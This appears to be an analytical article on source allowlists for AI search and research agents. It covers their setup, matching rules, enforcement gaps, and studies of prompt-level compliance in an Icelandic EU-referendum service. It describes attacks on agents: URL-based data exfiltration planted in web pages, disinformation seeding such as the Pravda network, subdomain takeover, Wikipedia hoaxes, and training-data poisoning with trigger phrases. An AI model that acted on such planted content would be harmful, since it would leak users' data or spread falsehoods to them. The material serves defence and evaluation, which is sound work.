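# Trusted-source allowlists for AI agents and how they fail

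## What a trusted-source allowlist is and what it assumes

A trusted-source allowlist, or source allowlist, is a list of websites or publishers that someone has approved as the only sources an AI agent may use as evidence. A site or publisher on the list is a listed source. An agent here is a language model with access to software that searches the web and opens pages. The open web mixes official guidance with forum posts, advertising and fabrication, so a company that deploys an agent for medical or financial questions usually wants some control over which of these the agent reads, and an allowlist is the simplest control available.

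Retrieval is the step in which a system fetches documents for the model to read before it answers. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for search in its Claude AI models, the model decides from the prompt whether to search. Anthropic's servers run the search and return results, each with an address, a title and the date the site was last updated. The model may search again before writing an answer with citations, which each quote up to 150 characters of the source. A question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, while a comparison can take ten or more. A deep-research agent runs many searches on one question and writes a report with citations.

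OpenAI's developer guide *Web search* includes a sample request that asks a GPT model to search for how doctors use the drug semaglutide to treat diabetes. The request comes with a list of five allowed domains: PubMed (the US government's index of biomedical papers), the trial register ClinicalTrials.gov, the World Health Organization, and two US agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The model writes a query, and the search software returns results only from those domains. The model can then open a page, look for a passage in it, and write an answer with links.

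The list would keep a clinic's sales page for semaglutide from reaching the model, however well the page matched the query, but it would also keep out a good newspaper article. It only filters search results, and doesn't control how the model reads the pages that get through or which of two conflicting pages it follows. The sample request also blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia, which looks redundant because none of them is among the five allowed sites. Developers can ask for every address the model consulted. OpenAI notes that this record is often longer than the list of citations, so the links under an answer often don't show everything the model read.

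### Two jobs for one setting

Developers use allowlists for two purposes, and the same software setting serves both. One is to stop an agent from sending private data to unknown sites. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the attack. Loading a web page sends its URL to the server that hosts it, and a URL can have extra text on the end. An attacker plants instructions in a page that induce the agent to load a URL on the attacker's server with, say, the user's email address added. The attacker then reads the data in the server's log, and the user may notice nothing. An allowlist limits the sites to which an agent can send such a request. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, which covers the function that opens whole pages, recommends the allowed-domains setting for this purpose, along with capping the number of requests or switching the function off.

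OpenAI decided that a list of well-known sites was too weak a defence here, partly because a trusted site can forward a visitor elsewhere. Its software instead checks whether the exact address already appears in an independent index of the public web. If it does, the address is unlikely to contain one user's secrets. OpenAI states that the check does not guarantee that the page's content is trustworthy, so an address that is safe to load can still lead to false information.

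The other purpose, which a source allowlist as defined above serves, is to keep bad evidence out of answers. The two purposes call for different lists. For example, sending a request to a large public forum is fairly safe because an outsider can't read its server logs, but the forum is a poor source for the dose of a drug. A security team's list may therefore be a very poor guide to the quality of the sites' content.

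### What goes on a list

The most common entry is a domain, which normally covers its subdomains too. OpenAI accepts up to 100 allowed domains in a request. Parallel's *Source Policy*, from a company that sells web search to developers of agents, limits allowed and blocked entries to 200 combined. Providers also differ in what an entry covers. An entry for a specific subdomain covers only that subdomain under the rules in Anthropic's *Server tools*. Parallel drops a leading "www", so if a developer copies a "www" address from the browser, the entry covers the whole domain, including its other subdomains.

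An entry can also be narrower than a domain. A path prefix limits it to one section of a site, for example the guideline pages of a health agency without its press releases or blog. Parallel matches whole path segments, so an entry ending in "blog" admits the blog and its posts but not a section named "blogroll". Anthropic's search tool accepts paths, but in its fetch tool an entry with a path matches nothing. For broader entries, Parallel lets a developer allow a whole extension such as .gov or .org. Only US government bodies can hold a .gov address, whereas practically anyone can buy a .org.

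Different people can write the list, too. In August 2026, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced in *Web Search in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds domain and published date filtering* (2026) that agents on its platform could pass their own lists of included and excluded domains with each search, while administrators could set an allowlist at the gateway through which searches pass. It recommended the feature for regulated industries, among others. Ordinary users can also write lists. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2* described the option to search specific websites as a key addition to ChatGPT's deep-research agent. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the agent searches only the sites the user has named unless the user turns on a switch that lets it search the rest of the web as well. The agent then gives the named sites more weight, so the list becomes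 a preference.

It matters a lot whether software or the model applies the list. A hard filter is a rule in the search or fetch software that blocks unlisted sites whatever the model does. A prompt-level list is an instruction that the model may or may not follow. OpenAI's guide has an example of each, both about semaglutide. The request about treating diabetes uses a hard filter. The request for a report on the drug's economic impact has no filter, only an instruction to prioritise peer-reviewed research, health organisations, regulators and pharmaceutical earnings reports.

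Medical allowlists often approve sources by publisher. OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinicians' questions, licenses much of its evidence base. Its agreement with the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine* covers everything that the journal and four sister titles have published since 1990. Pennic (2026), in *Wiley and OpenEvidence Partner to Integrate Peer-Reviewed Medical Research into Clinical AI*, reported a further deal in March 2026 with the academic publisher Wiley. Cochrane, whose reviews of medical research are part of the Wiley deal, says that the deal also includes more than 400 Wiley journals and books, and that more than 40% of US physicians use OpenEvidence. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of eleven early evaluations, describes the design as retrieval from curated sources with explicit citations.

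A licence of this sort approves papers in bulk. The same contract covers an article from 1990 and one from last month, and it takes effect without anyone having to look at either. OpenEvidence's *Why Was This Source Cited?* describes labels for references that are highly relevant, come from top journals or are new research. These labels help readers tell papers apart, but they don't establish whether a finding has held up.

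Some services choose the sources themselves. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare* offers hospitals a clinical search over millions of peer-reviewed studies, guidelines and public health sources. The system picks the sources for each question, and customers do not filter them. Hospital administrators decide which staff may use the search but otherwise trust OpenAI's choice of sources, although clinicians can follow the citations.

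OpenAI also offers a plugin that connects ChatGPT to nine official public databases. According to OpenAI's *Using Healthcare Public Data in ChatGPT and Codex*, federal reports of adverse drug events do not establish that a product caused an event or how often the event occurs, and the standard register of drug names does not establish the right dose. An agent could therefore quote either database word for word and still mislead a patient.

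The most restrictive arrangement is a curated corpus, a fixed collection of documents that an institution has vetted and from which the agent retrieves. UpToDate Expert AI, from the information company Wolters Kluwer, answers clinicians' questions from UpToDate, a medical reference that specialists write and update. Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI and the future of clinical knowledge* argues against "undifferentiated ingestion of the entire medical literature", on the ground that clinical decisions depend on discerning which evidence matters, and when. This argument has some force, because an editor can read a trial and judge it too weak to change practice, which a list of domains cannot do.

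Wolters Kluwer has also made the stronger claim that closing the system off from the wider web eliminates the chance of hallucination, a model's invention of facts, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market*. The company's later testing supports a weaker claim. In *A Measured Approach to Evaluating AI at the Point of Care*, Dardas, Rabinowitz and colleagues put 1,066 queries to the system and examined 15,681 claims in its answers. They flagged 608 of these, or 3.9%, as possibly coming from the model's training and not from UpToDate. The test has a false-positive rate of 1% to 4%, so the true figure could be anywhere from near zero to about 3%, and some of the flagged claims were correct anyway. Still, restricting what a model retrieves cannot remove what it learned in training.

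### From the site to the claim

Medical evidence reaches an agent in several kinds of documents that depend on one another. A preprint is a research paper that its authors post publicly before peer review, in which other specialists examine it for a journal. A systematic review gathers all research on a question by a stated method. A meta-analysis statistically pools the results of several studies, often as part of a systematic review. A clinical guideline is an official or professional body's recommendations for treating patients, based on reviews where possible. A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper it published.

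When a filter admits one of these documents, the software has established only that the address matches an entry on the list. The list's author inferred everything else in advance, without having seen most of the documents, many of which did not yet exist. Suppose the semaglutide agent opens a treatment guideline on a listed site and repeats its advice. Concluding that the advice is true because the site has a good reputation takes four steps.

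1. The site is reputable, so this page is. The step fails where members of the public can post or edit text on a site that somebody else runs.
2. The page is reputable, so the document on it is. A respected scholarly site may host a preprint that no reviewer has examined. A journal may also have retracted the paper, or a paper on which the document relies.
3. The document is sound, so this version is current. The step fails when the guideline is superseded, meaning that the same body has replaced it with a later version.
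4. The version is current, so the claim is true. It fails when another body of equal standing recommends something different, or when the same body later reverses itself.

The risk of failure compounds across the four steps. If, for illustration, each step held 95% of the time given that the earlier ones held, all four would hold about 81% of the time (0.95 to the fourth power). Nobody has measured the real rates for a typical list, and they surely vary a great deal from site to site. A regulator's page of drug labels, which outsiders cannot edit, is hardly exposed at the first step but quite exposed at the third, while roughly the reverse is true of an encyclopedia that anyone can edit.

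Some settings bear on the later steps, though less directly than their names suggest. AWS lets an agent restrict results to a range of publication dates, and Parallel lets a developer set a start date. These filters check when a page was published, but not whether its publisher has since replaced it. They can therefore exclude a 2019 guideline that is still in force and include one from last spring that has already been replaced. An agent using Anthropic's fetch tool may also read an outdated version of a page, because the tool stores copies for reuse.

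The editors of a curated corpus have already taken the first steps in the chain by hand, but the last step remains, and ordinary testing can easily miss it. Dardas and colleagues report that UpToDate Expert AI gave clinically aligned information on 99.9% of more than 15,000 criteria. UpToDate's own physician editors wrote those criteria, largely to check whether answers are faithful to UpToDate's content and standards. That is worth measuring, but an answer that faithfully repeated a mistake in an UpToDate article could still pass.

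## How a list is enforced, and what it gains and costs

An allowlist has an effect only when software, or the model itself, applies it to an address. A hard filter does this by comparing the address with each entry on the list, which is easier to get wrong than it looks.

### Matching an address

An address such as www.nejm.org/browse consists of a host (www.nejm.org) and a path (/browse). Software has to read the host from the right, because whoever holds nejm.org can create any name that ends in ".nejm.org", and nobody else can. A filter that only looked for the characters "nejm.org" would also admit nejm.org.example.com, which belongs to the owner of example.com, and notnejm.org, which anyone could register. To be safe, a filter should admit a host only if it equals an allowlist entry or ends in a dot followed by the entry.

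Parallel treats paths as case-sensitive, so an entry for "/Guidelines" does not match "/guidelines". A developer can also combine an allowed list with an excluded one, for example to allow a health agency's site but not its archive. A page must then match an allowed entry and no excluded one. If the exclusions cover everything on the allowed list, the search returns nothing.

A redirect occurs when a server answers a request by sending the visitor to a different address. A filter that checks only the address the agent requested may let in a page from an unlisted site, so it has to check every address along the way, including the last. Redirects can also make a listed page look unlisted, because some search tools return links that pass through their own servers. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, had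 to follow such links to their targets to identify the sites a model had cited.

One list of trusted domains includes doi.org, a service that gives academic papers permanent links and forwards readers to whichever publisher hosts the paper. A filter that checked only the first address would admit almost every academic publisher through doi.org, including those with poor journals. The doi.org entry would have no effect if the filter checked only the final address, because each publisher would then need its own entry on the list.

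### Approving an exact address

Besides redirects, OpenAI chose not to rely on lists of trusted sites to stop data theft because strict lists cause too many false alarms. People visit far more sites than any short list can hold, so they get frequent warnings about harmless links and learn to click through them without thinking.

OpenAI instead checks web addresses against an index of public ones. The index is built by a crawler with no access to users' conversations, so it is unlikely to contain an address with somebody's email added to the end. When an address isn't in the index, the agent either tries a different site or shows the user a warning and waits for a decision. The check protects data but doesn't verify content, so a fabricated article would pass once the crawler had found it.

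Browser security had a similar problem a decade earlier. Content Security Policy lets a website give the browser a list of hosts from which it may run scripts, so that code injected by an attacker won't run. In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, a 2016 study from Google, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues searched about 100 billion pages for such policies and found that attackers could bypass 94.72% of the distinct ones. According to the summary of the HITB talk *We Broke all CSPs and You Won’t Believe What Happened Next!*, 75.81% were bypassable because of their host lists. The remedy was to approve individual scripts instead of hosts, using a one-time code or a fingerprint of the script's contents. Later, Roth, Barron and colleagues showed in *Complex Security Policy* that attackers could get around even careful-looking lists through domains that had expired or that the site's operators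 had mistyped. Source allowlists have the same weakness, since a stranger can buy a lapsed domain while it is still on the list.

### Filtering searches, filtering pages, or asking the model

If a developer filters only the search results, the agent may still reach an unlisted page by following a link from a listed one or opening an address that the user has pasted in. Filtering only the pages that the agent opens isn't enough either, because search results usually include titles and excerpts, and the model can draw on an excerpt from an unlisted page. A complete hard filter therefore has to cover both searching and opening pages, and a setting for one doesn't necessarily apply to the other. For example, Parallel names four products that accept its source policy, and Extract, its function for pulling text from web pages, is not among them.

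It's also hard to confirm from citations that a filter worked. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which studies online disinformation, tested two models for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). One of them, Claude Sonnet 5, searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. GDI's analysts had to read the answers to work out which sources the model had used. Anyone auditing a list therefore needs the record of what the agent requested.

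A prompt-level list leaves the search unfiltered, and the model decides which results to use. The appeal is that the model can go beyond the list when the listed sources have nothing useful. Parallel advises most developers to state a preference in the request rather than use its hard filters, which it warns can considerably reduce the quality of results. It recommends the filters only where a task has to stay within an approved collection, needs one known publisher, or must avoid particular sites. Whether this is good advice depends on how closely a model follows a stated preference, which has now been measured.

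### An Icelandic test of a list in the prompt

Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service, answers the public's questions about the European Union. It is state-funded but editorially independent. In 2026 it was preparing to relaunch with AI-written answers, ahead of a referendum planned for 29 August on whether Iceland should resume talks on joining the EU. Before the launch, Einarsson and colleagues compared two versions of the system, both built on Google's Gemini models.

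One version answered from a curated corpus of about 670 articles that experts wrote for the service between 2011 and 2013. The other searched the open web, and its prompt listed trusted domains, including EU institutions, Icelandic ministries, statistics offices, scholarly sites and a few news outlets. The team took the list from esbvaktin.is, an independent fact-checking project about the referendum, and had a language model write 287 questions from material on the same site. Most required reasoning about policy or the positions in the debate. Both versions answered every question.

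To measure the list's effect, the team put each question to the web-search version twice more, once with the full prompt and once without the section on choosing sources. Of the 574 requests, 549 succeeded. The list raised the share of citations going to listed domains from 12% of 1,330 to 21% of 1,183, or from roughly 160 citations to roughly 250. Even with the list, over 900 citations went to other domains.

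The prompt allowed other reputable sources where they added something that the listed ones didn't cover, so some of the unlisted citations were legitimate and the model disobeyed its instructions less often than four times out of five. The unlisted sources weren't all poor, either. The model cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, 50 times in each run, and each citation counted as a departure because RÚV is not on the list. The experiment measured compliance with the list, not the quality of the citations. Still, a developer who writes a list because only listed sources are acceptable would find most of the model's citations unacceptable.

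The version prepared for the public used the same model and questions as the experiment and almost the same prompt, but it never cited RÚV in 287 answers and drew heavily on Útvarp Saga, a broadcaster whose audience leans nationalist. In the experiment, Útvarp Saga got only 10 citations in each run. As far as Einarsson and colleagues could tell, the setups differed only in how the software collected the citations and in running a few days apart. So an incidental detail of the setup may have affected the model's choice of outlets more than the list did. A developer who measures compliance in one setup can't assume it will hold in another, though this is much less of a problem with a hard filter.

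### What the reviewers made of the sources

Five reviewers then completed 551 evaluations of 449 answers from the two versions. They scored each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria and separately flagged any cited source they thought unfit.

| | Curated corpus | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Answers reviewed | 262 | 187 |
| Answers with at least one flagged source | 16 (6%) | 65 (35%) |
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
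| Factually accurate, all evaluations | 71.0% | 80.7% |
| Factually accurate, answered questions only | 89% | 85% |
| Publishable with minor edits, all evaluations | 52.4% | 67.3% |
| Publishable with minor edits, answered questions only | 87% | 72% |

Reviewers judged the vetted articles and the web pages by different criteria, so the gap between 6% and 35% doesn't measure how much more trustworthy the vetted articles were. They could flag an article from the corpus only for being out of date, because editors had already approved it, but they could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant. The study could not have found bias in the corpus because nobody was looking for it.

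Reviewers raised 110 flags against web sources, 87 of them for untrustworthiness. They flagged about a tenth of the 1,088 sources cited. In their comments, they objected most often to partisan outlets and opinion pieces. They also complained 15 times that an answer cited a secondary report when the original document was available, an objection that can apply to even the most reputable site.

An editor could easily miss these problems by reading the answer alone. Answers with a flagged source addressed the question about as often as the others (90% against 93%), and the reviewers found no significant difference in how well they read or how often they contained made-up information. But the reviewers judged only 47% of them publishable, against 81% of the others, so a careful overall judgment can catch some of these problems.

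Vetting the corpus reduced its coverage. Of the 179 questions on which reviewers scored both versions, the web version answered 82 that the corpus version didn't, while the reverse was true of 8. The model stated that there wasn't enough information in 87% of the corpus answers that failed to address the question. Einarsson and colleagues regard this as close to what a public service should do, which seems right, but it doesn't much help someone who needs an answer before voting.

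These refusals also lowered the corpus version's other scores, since an answer that declines the question tends to fail on scope and publishability too. Among answers that addressed the question, the difference in accuracy was no longer significant, and the corpus version scored higher on the relevance of its sources, the quality of its Icelandic and readiness for publication. This comparison is only exploratory, because each version answered a different set of questions and the corpus may have covered the easier ones.

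The reviewers were three master's students, one doctoral student and one undergraduate, whom the team chose for their background in European affairs. More than one reviewer scored the same answer in only 82 cases, and two reviewers independently flagged a source in just six answers, too few to show whether another reviewer would have raised the same flags. When two reviewers scored the same answer, they agreed 63% of the time on whether it was publishable. The reviewers could also see which version had produced each answer. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that people with this background may hold pro-EU views that affected their judgment of sources. The study covers one service in one language during one campaign, and none of its questions came from the public.

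The prompt experiment's result is the more reliable of the two because it rests on software counting web addresses, not on anyone's opinion of them. Neither part of the study tested a hard filter on live web search, which is what most people mean by an allowlist. Such a filter's coverage would presumably fall between that of the two versions. It would avoid much of the corpus's handicap, which was that it had no articles after 2013.

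### How much of the web a list leaves out

The range of sites that AI search tools normally cite gives some idea of what a hard filter could exclude. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran 55,936 queries through six AI search tools and through Google and Bing. The results included 124,287 different domains, about 37% of which appeared only in the AI tools' answers. The AI tools also tended to cite less popular sites than the search engines did.

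Parallel accepts at most 200 entries in a list, which would cover less than 0.2% of those domains if each entry named one of them. That figure overstates the loss, because a few large sites account for many of the citations, and the queries came mostly from trending topics such as entertainment and sport, for which no one would use a list of medical journals. The AI tools' sources were also no more credible than those of the ordinary search engines, so a wider range did not bring better evidence overall. The loss probably matters mainly for unusual questions, where the only good page may be on a site that the list's author had never heard of.

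A list can also be much narrower in one language than in another. The news outlets on the Icelandic team's list include Reuters, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ and an Irish fishing paper, but no Icelandic-language newsroom. As a hard filter, the list would have cut an Icelandic public service off from nearly all Icelandic reporting on the country's referendum.

### What a list keeps out

A hard filter stops any attack that depends on the model reading a new or obscure site. Einarsson and colleagues mention a journalist who put a fabricated claim on a personal web page and saw mainstream AI assistants repeat it as fact within a day. An agent with a hard filter would never have retrieved the page. The filter also blocks unlisted sites made to look respectable, because it compares addresses and ignores appearance. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) describes research by the think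 tank Demos in which about one in six of 3,000 answers from five AI models supported or amplified claims from a Russian front organisation under EU sanctions. Demos warned of false material placed on credible-looking sites so that chatbots would take it for a reliable source.

A blocklist, which names the sites to exclude, offers much weaker protection against new sites. Its author has to find each one after it appears, whereas an allowlist keeps a new site out until someone adds it. This difference matters when an operator can create sites by the dozen, as with the Pravda network.

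The network takes its name from the Russian word for truth. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it had about 150 sites, some 40 of them in Russian with names referring to Ukrainian regions. The sites produced no original reporting and republished material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, but hardly anyone seems to read its sites. The Decoder put one site's traffic at fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

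Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) argued in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network wrote for machines, deliberately planting claims where chatbots would retrieve them. Others call this tactic "LLM grooming". They quoted John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling a conference there that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". They were writing for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods 33% of the time.

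In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed both the figure and the explanation. They objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts or its scoring rules, had used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and had counted some answers in which the chatbot identified the claim as disinformation. In their own test, run from Manchester and Bern, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, several times each, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim. About 8% cited a Pravda site, and most of those called the claim unverified or linked it to disinformation.

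They attributed these citations to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Their main evidence was which questions produced a citation. Asking whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia could lead to a Pravda site, because the claim appeared only in stories like those on Pravda sites. No Pravda site was cited when the question was whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, which the mainstream press has covered at length. They reasoned that if flooding the web had corrupted the models in general, Pravda citations should have turned up across all the questions.

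This is fairly good evidence against a general corruption of the models, but weaker evidence against deliberate seeding. An operator who wanted to influence chatbots would do best on topics that nobody else covers, and publishing millions of articles is one way to reach those topics without knowing in advance which they are. Alyukov and colleagues say they can't rule out such a campaign. They think it unlikely because a deliberate campaign would concentrate on neglected topics, whereas the network translates everything in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But both explanations can be true, since NewsGuard's is about why someone published the articles and the data-void account is about why a chatbot used them. Lawfare describes both processes.

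Later studies suggest that the choice of questions explains much of the disagreement over numbers. For *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) automatically generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Fewer than 10% of answers aligned with Kremlin narratives even when the question came from propaganda, and fewer still when it came from news. GDI asked only about known data voids. Both models it tested repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers, though Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of those cases and Mistral Large in only 20%. The risk is evidently small for a typical user but quite large for someone who asks about an obscure rumour.

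A hard filter blocks the Pravda sites whichever explanation is right, but the explanation affects what the user gets instead. If the agent cited these sites because no one else had written on the subject, blocking them leaves it with nothing to cite, and a good answer would have to state that. GDI tested a blocklist of 191 sites on Claude. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the blocklist and for only one with it. But removing these sources did not ensure correct answers, since 10 answers agreed with the false claim in one condition and 13 in the other. With so few answers, the test could have missed a real effect, and an allowlist would also have removed any unlisted sites that repeated the claim.

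Pravda may be getting a disproportionate share of attention. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, examined 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during the 2026 Latvian election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 4.0% of answers in Latvian, 9.8% of those in English and 34.6% of those in Russian. The Pravda network accounted for 1% of the citations to such sources. Most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions, generally on well-documented topics, so data voids can't be the main explanation. These sites are well known, so an allowlist would easily exclude them, but its author would need to find enough good Russian-language sources to replace them.

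Some of the Pravda network's claims can get past an allowlist through a listed site. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly cited Pravda pages, so an agent allowed to read Wikipedia could encounter the claims there without visiting the network.

### Who gets to decide

Few people would object to leaving the Pravda network off a list, but most decisions are less clear. Whoever makes them controls which accounts of a subject the agent's users will see. Einarsson and colleagues raise this as an objection to hard lists in public services. They argue that a list improves reliability but concentrates editorial power in its keeper, which is uncomfortable for a public body and in tension with open access to information. They add that people don't agree on what makes a source trustworthy.

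Their own list illustrates the problem. It omits RÚV, which the Icelandic public rates as the most politically independent outlet. It classes the site of European Movement Ireland, an organisation that promotes ties with the EU, as a reputable news outlet, although the same prompt prohibits using advocacy groups as evidence for facts. One reviewer flagged an article from Iceland's European Movement as partisan. There is no reason to suspect that anyone biased the list on purpose. A doctoral student's fact-checking project had classified the domains for its own use, and a state-funded service then used the classification as guidance during a referendum campaign.

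Governments can also influence what a list excludes. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model built for European languages, reports that the developers removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from the training data. They also cite the Latvian media regulator, which has restricted access to sites linked to Russian state media. Their main reason for the removal is the scale of Russian manipulation of the web, and the case is strong. But a government could use the same method just as effectively to keep its critics out of a model, and users could not tell from the answers.

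The objection is weaker than it first appears, because the software still selects sources when there is no list. When the Icelandic system searched the web with only a prompt-level list, its citations to Icelandic news went disproportionately to outlets with right-leaning audiences and never to the public broadcaster. That selection came from a search tool, a model and some formatting code rather than an editor's choice, and it shifted when the team changed how the software collected citations. A written list at least has an author, and critics can dispute its entries if the author publishes them, as Einarsson and colleagues did.

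How much the objection matters also depends on who is using the agent. A hospital is already responsible for choosing references for its clinicians, and they can look elsewhere. A public body that answers voters' questions has a duty to be even-handed, which a list can easily breach because the sources in an answer may all be sound and still take the same side. Einarsson and colleagues prefer lighter measures, such as showing readers where each claim comes from, having independent experts label sources, or letting users choose which sites to search. ChatGPT's deep-research agent already offers the last option, which gives the editorial power to users, who may well choose sites that confirm what they already believe.

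## Reputable sites that outsiders can write to

A hard filter treats everything at an allowlisted address alike, but different people may control different pages of a site, or even parts of the same page. User-generated content is text that members of the public can post or edit on a site run by someone else. Once the site is on the list, the filter admits this text along with whatever the site's staff wrote and checked.

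### One domain, several kinds of author

Vísir is a mainstream Icelandic news portal that 61% of the public rates as politically independent. Reviewers in the Icelandic study still flagged its pages eight times, either as untrustworthy or as irrelevant. Einarsson and colleagues found that every page flagged as untrustworthy was an opinion piece contributed by a member of the public.

Vísir publishes these pieces in a section clearly separate from its news, so readers can easily tell them apart, but a filter that matches the domain treats both the same. Eight flags from individual reviewers are far too few to show how common the problem is, but they illustrate how a fair rating of a whole site can be a poor guide to a page that its newsroom didn't write.

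A developer who knows about such a section can exclude it with a path rule if the site keeps it under its own path, but many sites mix outsiders' writing with their own. A newspaper article and its readers' comments usually share one address, so no address rule can admit the article without the comments. On Wikipedia, almost anyone can edit almost any article. An allowlist entry for the code-hosting site GitHub covers both a health agency's official software and a project that a stranger uploaded this morning, and strangers can usually post bug reports and comments on the official project too. Regulations.gov publishes comments from the public on rules that US agencies propose, so a list that allows every .gov address also admits those comments.

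Outsiders can sometimes publish on a site without the owner's knowledge. Large organisations often point a subdomain at a service they rent from a cloud company. If they stop renting the service but leave the pointer in place, somebody else may be able to claim the abandoned address and publish under the organisation's name. Security researchers call this a subdomain takeover. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Hijacking* (2025), the network security company Infoblox described a group it named Hazy Hawk. The group had taken over abandoned subdomains of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), universities and large companies, and used them to steer visitors towards scams and malware.

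The group targeted ordinary web users, not AI agents. But the CDC is on OpenAI's sample list for semaglutide, and an entry for cdc.gov would normally allow a hijacked subdomain too. Listing only www.cdc.gov is safer, except with a filter such as Parallel's that ignores the "www".

### Hoaxes on Wikipedia

Sites that anyone can edit rely on other people to notice and correct mistakes. This generally works for subjects that many people know about, but a false article on an obscure subject can last for years. In May 2005 an unregistered user added two unsourced sentences about Jar'Edo Wens, supposedly an Australian Aboriginal god, to the English Wikipedia. The name was probably "Jared Owens" with different spacing and punctuation. Nobody spotted the hoax until November 2014.

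A more elaborate case came to light in 2022. Over the previous ten years, an editor of the Chinese Wikipedia with the username Zhemao had written more than 200 interconnected articles about invented events in Russian history, including one about a nonexistent silver mine. The articles were detailed and had references, though some of these were to books or editions that don't exist. Zhemao claimed to have a doctorate from Moscow State University, and used at least four other accounts to fake support from other people. A novelist called Yifan became suspicious because the Russian Wikipedia had much shorter articles on the same subjects or none at all, and asked Russian speakers to check the references. Zhemao then admitted to having no advanced degree and not being fluent in Russian.

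Other editors had checked that the articles cited sources, but not that the more obscure sources supported the text. An AI agent could easily make the same mistake, since a page with many references looks reliable. Comparing language editions helped expose this hoax, but it isn't a dependable test, because false articles can spread to other editions. Another of Zhemao's articles, on Soviet deportations of Chinese people, earned "featured" status on the Chinese Wikipedia, and versions of it appeared in English, Arabic and Russian.

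A bad edit can also outlast its correction, because AI developers train models on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues pointed out that a snapshot preserves any false edit that is live when the page is copied, even if an editor removes it minutes later. They estimated that an attacker could have affected about 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles in this way if nobody had taken other precautions.

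Later work suggests that an attacker may not need to alter many documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 were enough to make models of very different sizes produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. That is a much cruder effect than getting a model to repeat a particular false claim, but a source allowlist protects against neither. When an agent reads the live page, the risk from a bad edit lasts only until someone corrects the page and the search tool refreshes its copy.

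### How often research agents read such pages

Content poisoning means placing false or promotional text where a system will retrieve and repeat it. It is worth an attacker's trouble only if agents regularly read pages that outsiders can write to. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech measured how often agents do this, using 176 questions in 11 topics. The topics included cancelling an internet subscription, choosing antivirus software, finding a restaurant, investing in cryptocurrency and taking supplements. The team chose subjects on which people value one another's experience and manipulation could be profitable, so the questions aren't a typical sample of what people ask.

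The researchers put the questions to three open-source deep-research systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They counted the pages that came from eight user-generated content platforms, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia. These platforms supplied 16.7% of the pages that Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% of STORM's and 23.4% of OmniThink's. They made up 16.9%, 18.6% and 18.9% of the citations in the finished reports, respectively. Reddit accounted for more than half of the user-generated pages that each system retrieved.

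The true share of pages that outsiders can write to is probably higher, because the eight platforms don't include every such site. Several of the published sample reports, for example, cite the customer forum of Xfinity, an American internet provider, which is not one of the eight.

The systems also retrieved some pages repeatedly. The team called a page recurring if a system retrieved it for at least two different questions on the same topic. Every system had recurring user-generated pages in at least 10 of the 11 topics, and STORM had 163 such pages. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube product-comparison video for 11 different questions. Co-STORM and STORM had 37 recurring pages in common, so one altered page could reach users of both. The numbers varied a lot by topic. STORM had 48 recurring pages on cancelling Xfinity but only one on supplements for weight loss, where official health sites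 probably filled the results instead.

For commercial systems, the team could see only the citations. Of the 5,157 citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, 12.1% were to the eight platforms, compared with three of 748 (0.4%) from OpenAI Deep Research. The gap could come from how the two systems search, which pages they select or which ones they cite.

A separate test on politics found a similar gap. Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026) collected 3,861 answers about American and Japanese political parties in May 2026 for *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*. They graded each cited publisher by how hard it would be for an outsider to place text there. The easiest grade covered platforms open to the public and sites that people run themselves. These made up at most 0.1% of GPT-5's citations in either country's test, but 12.9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's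 in the American test and 17.2% in the Japanese one.

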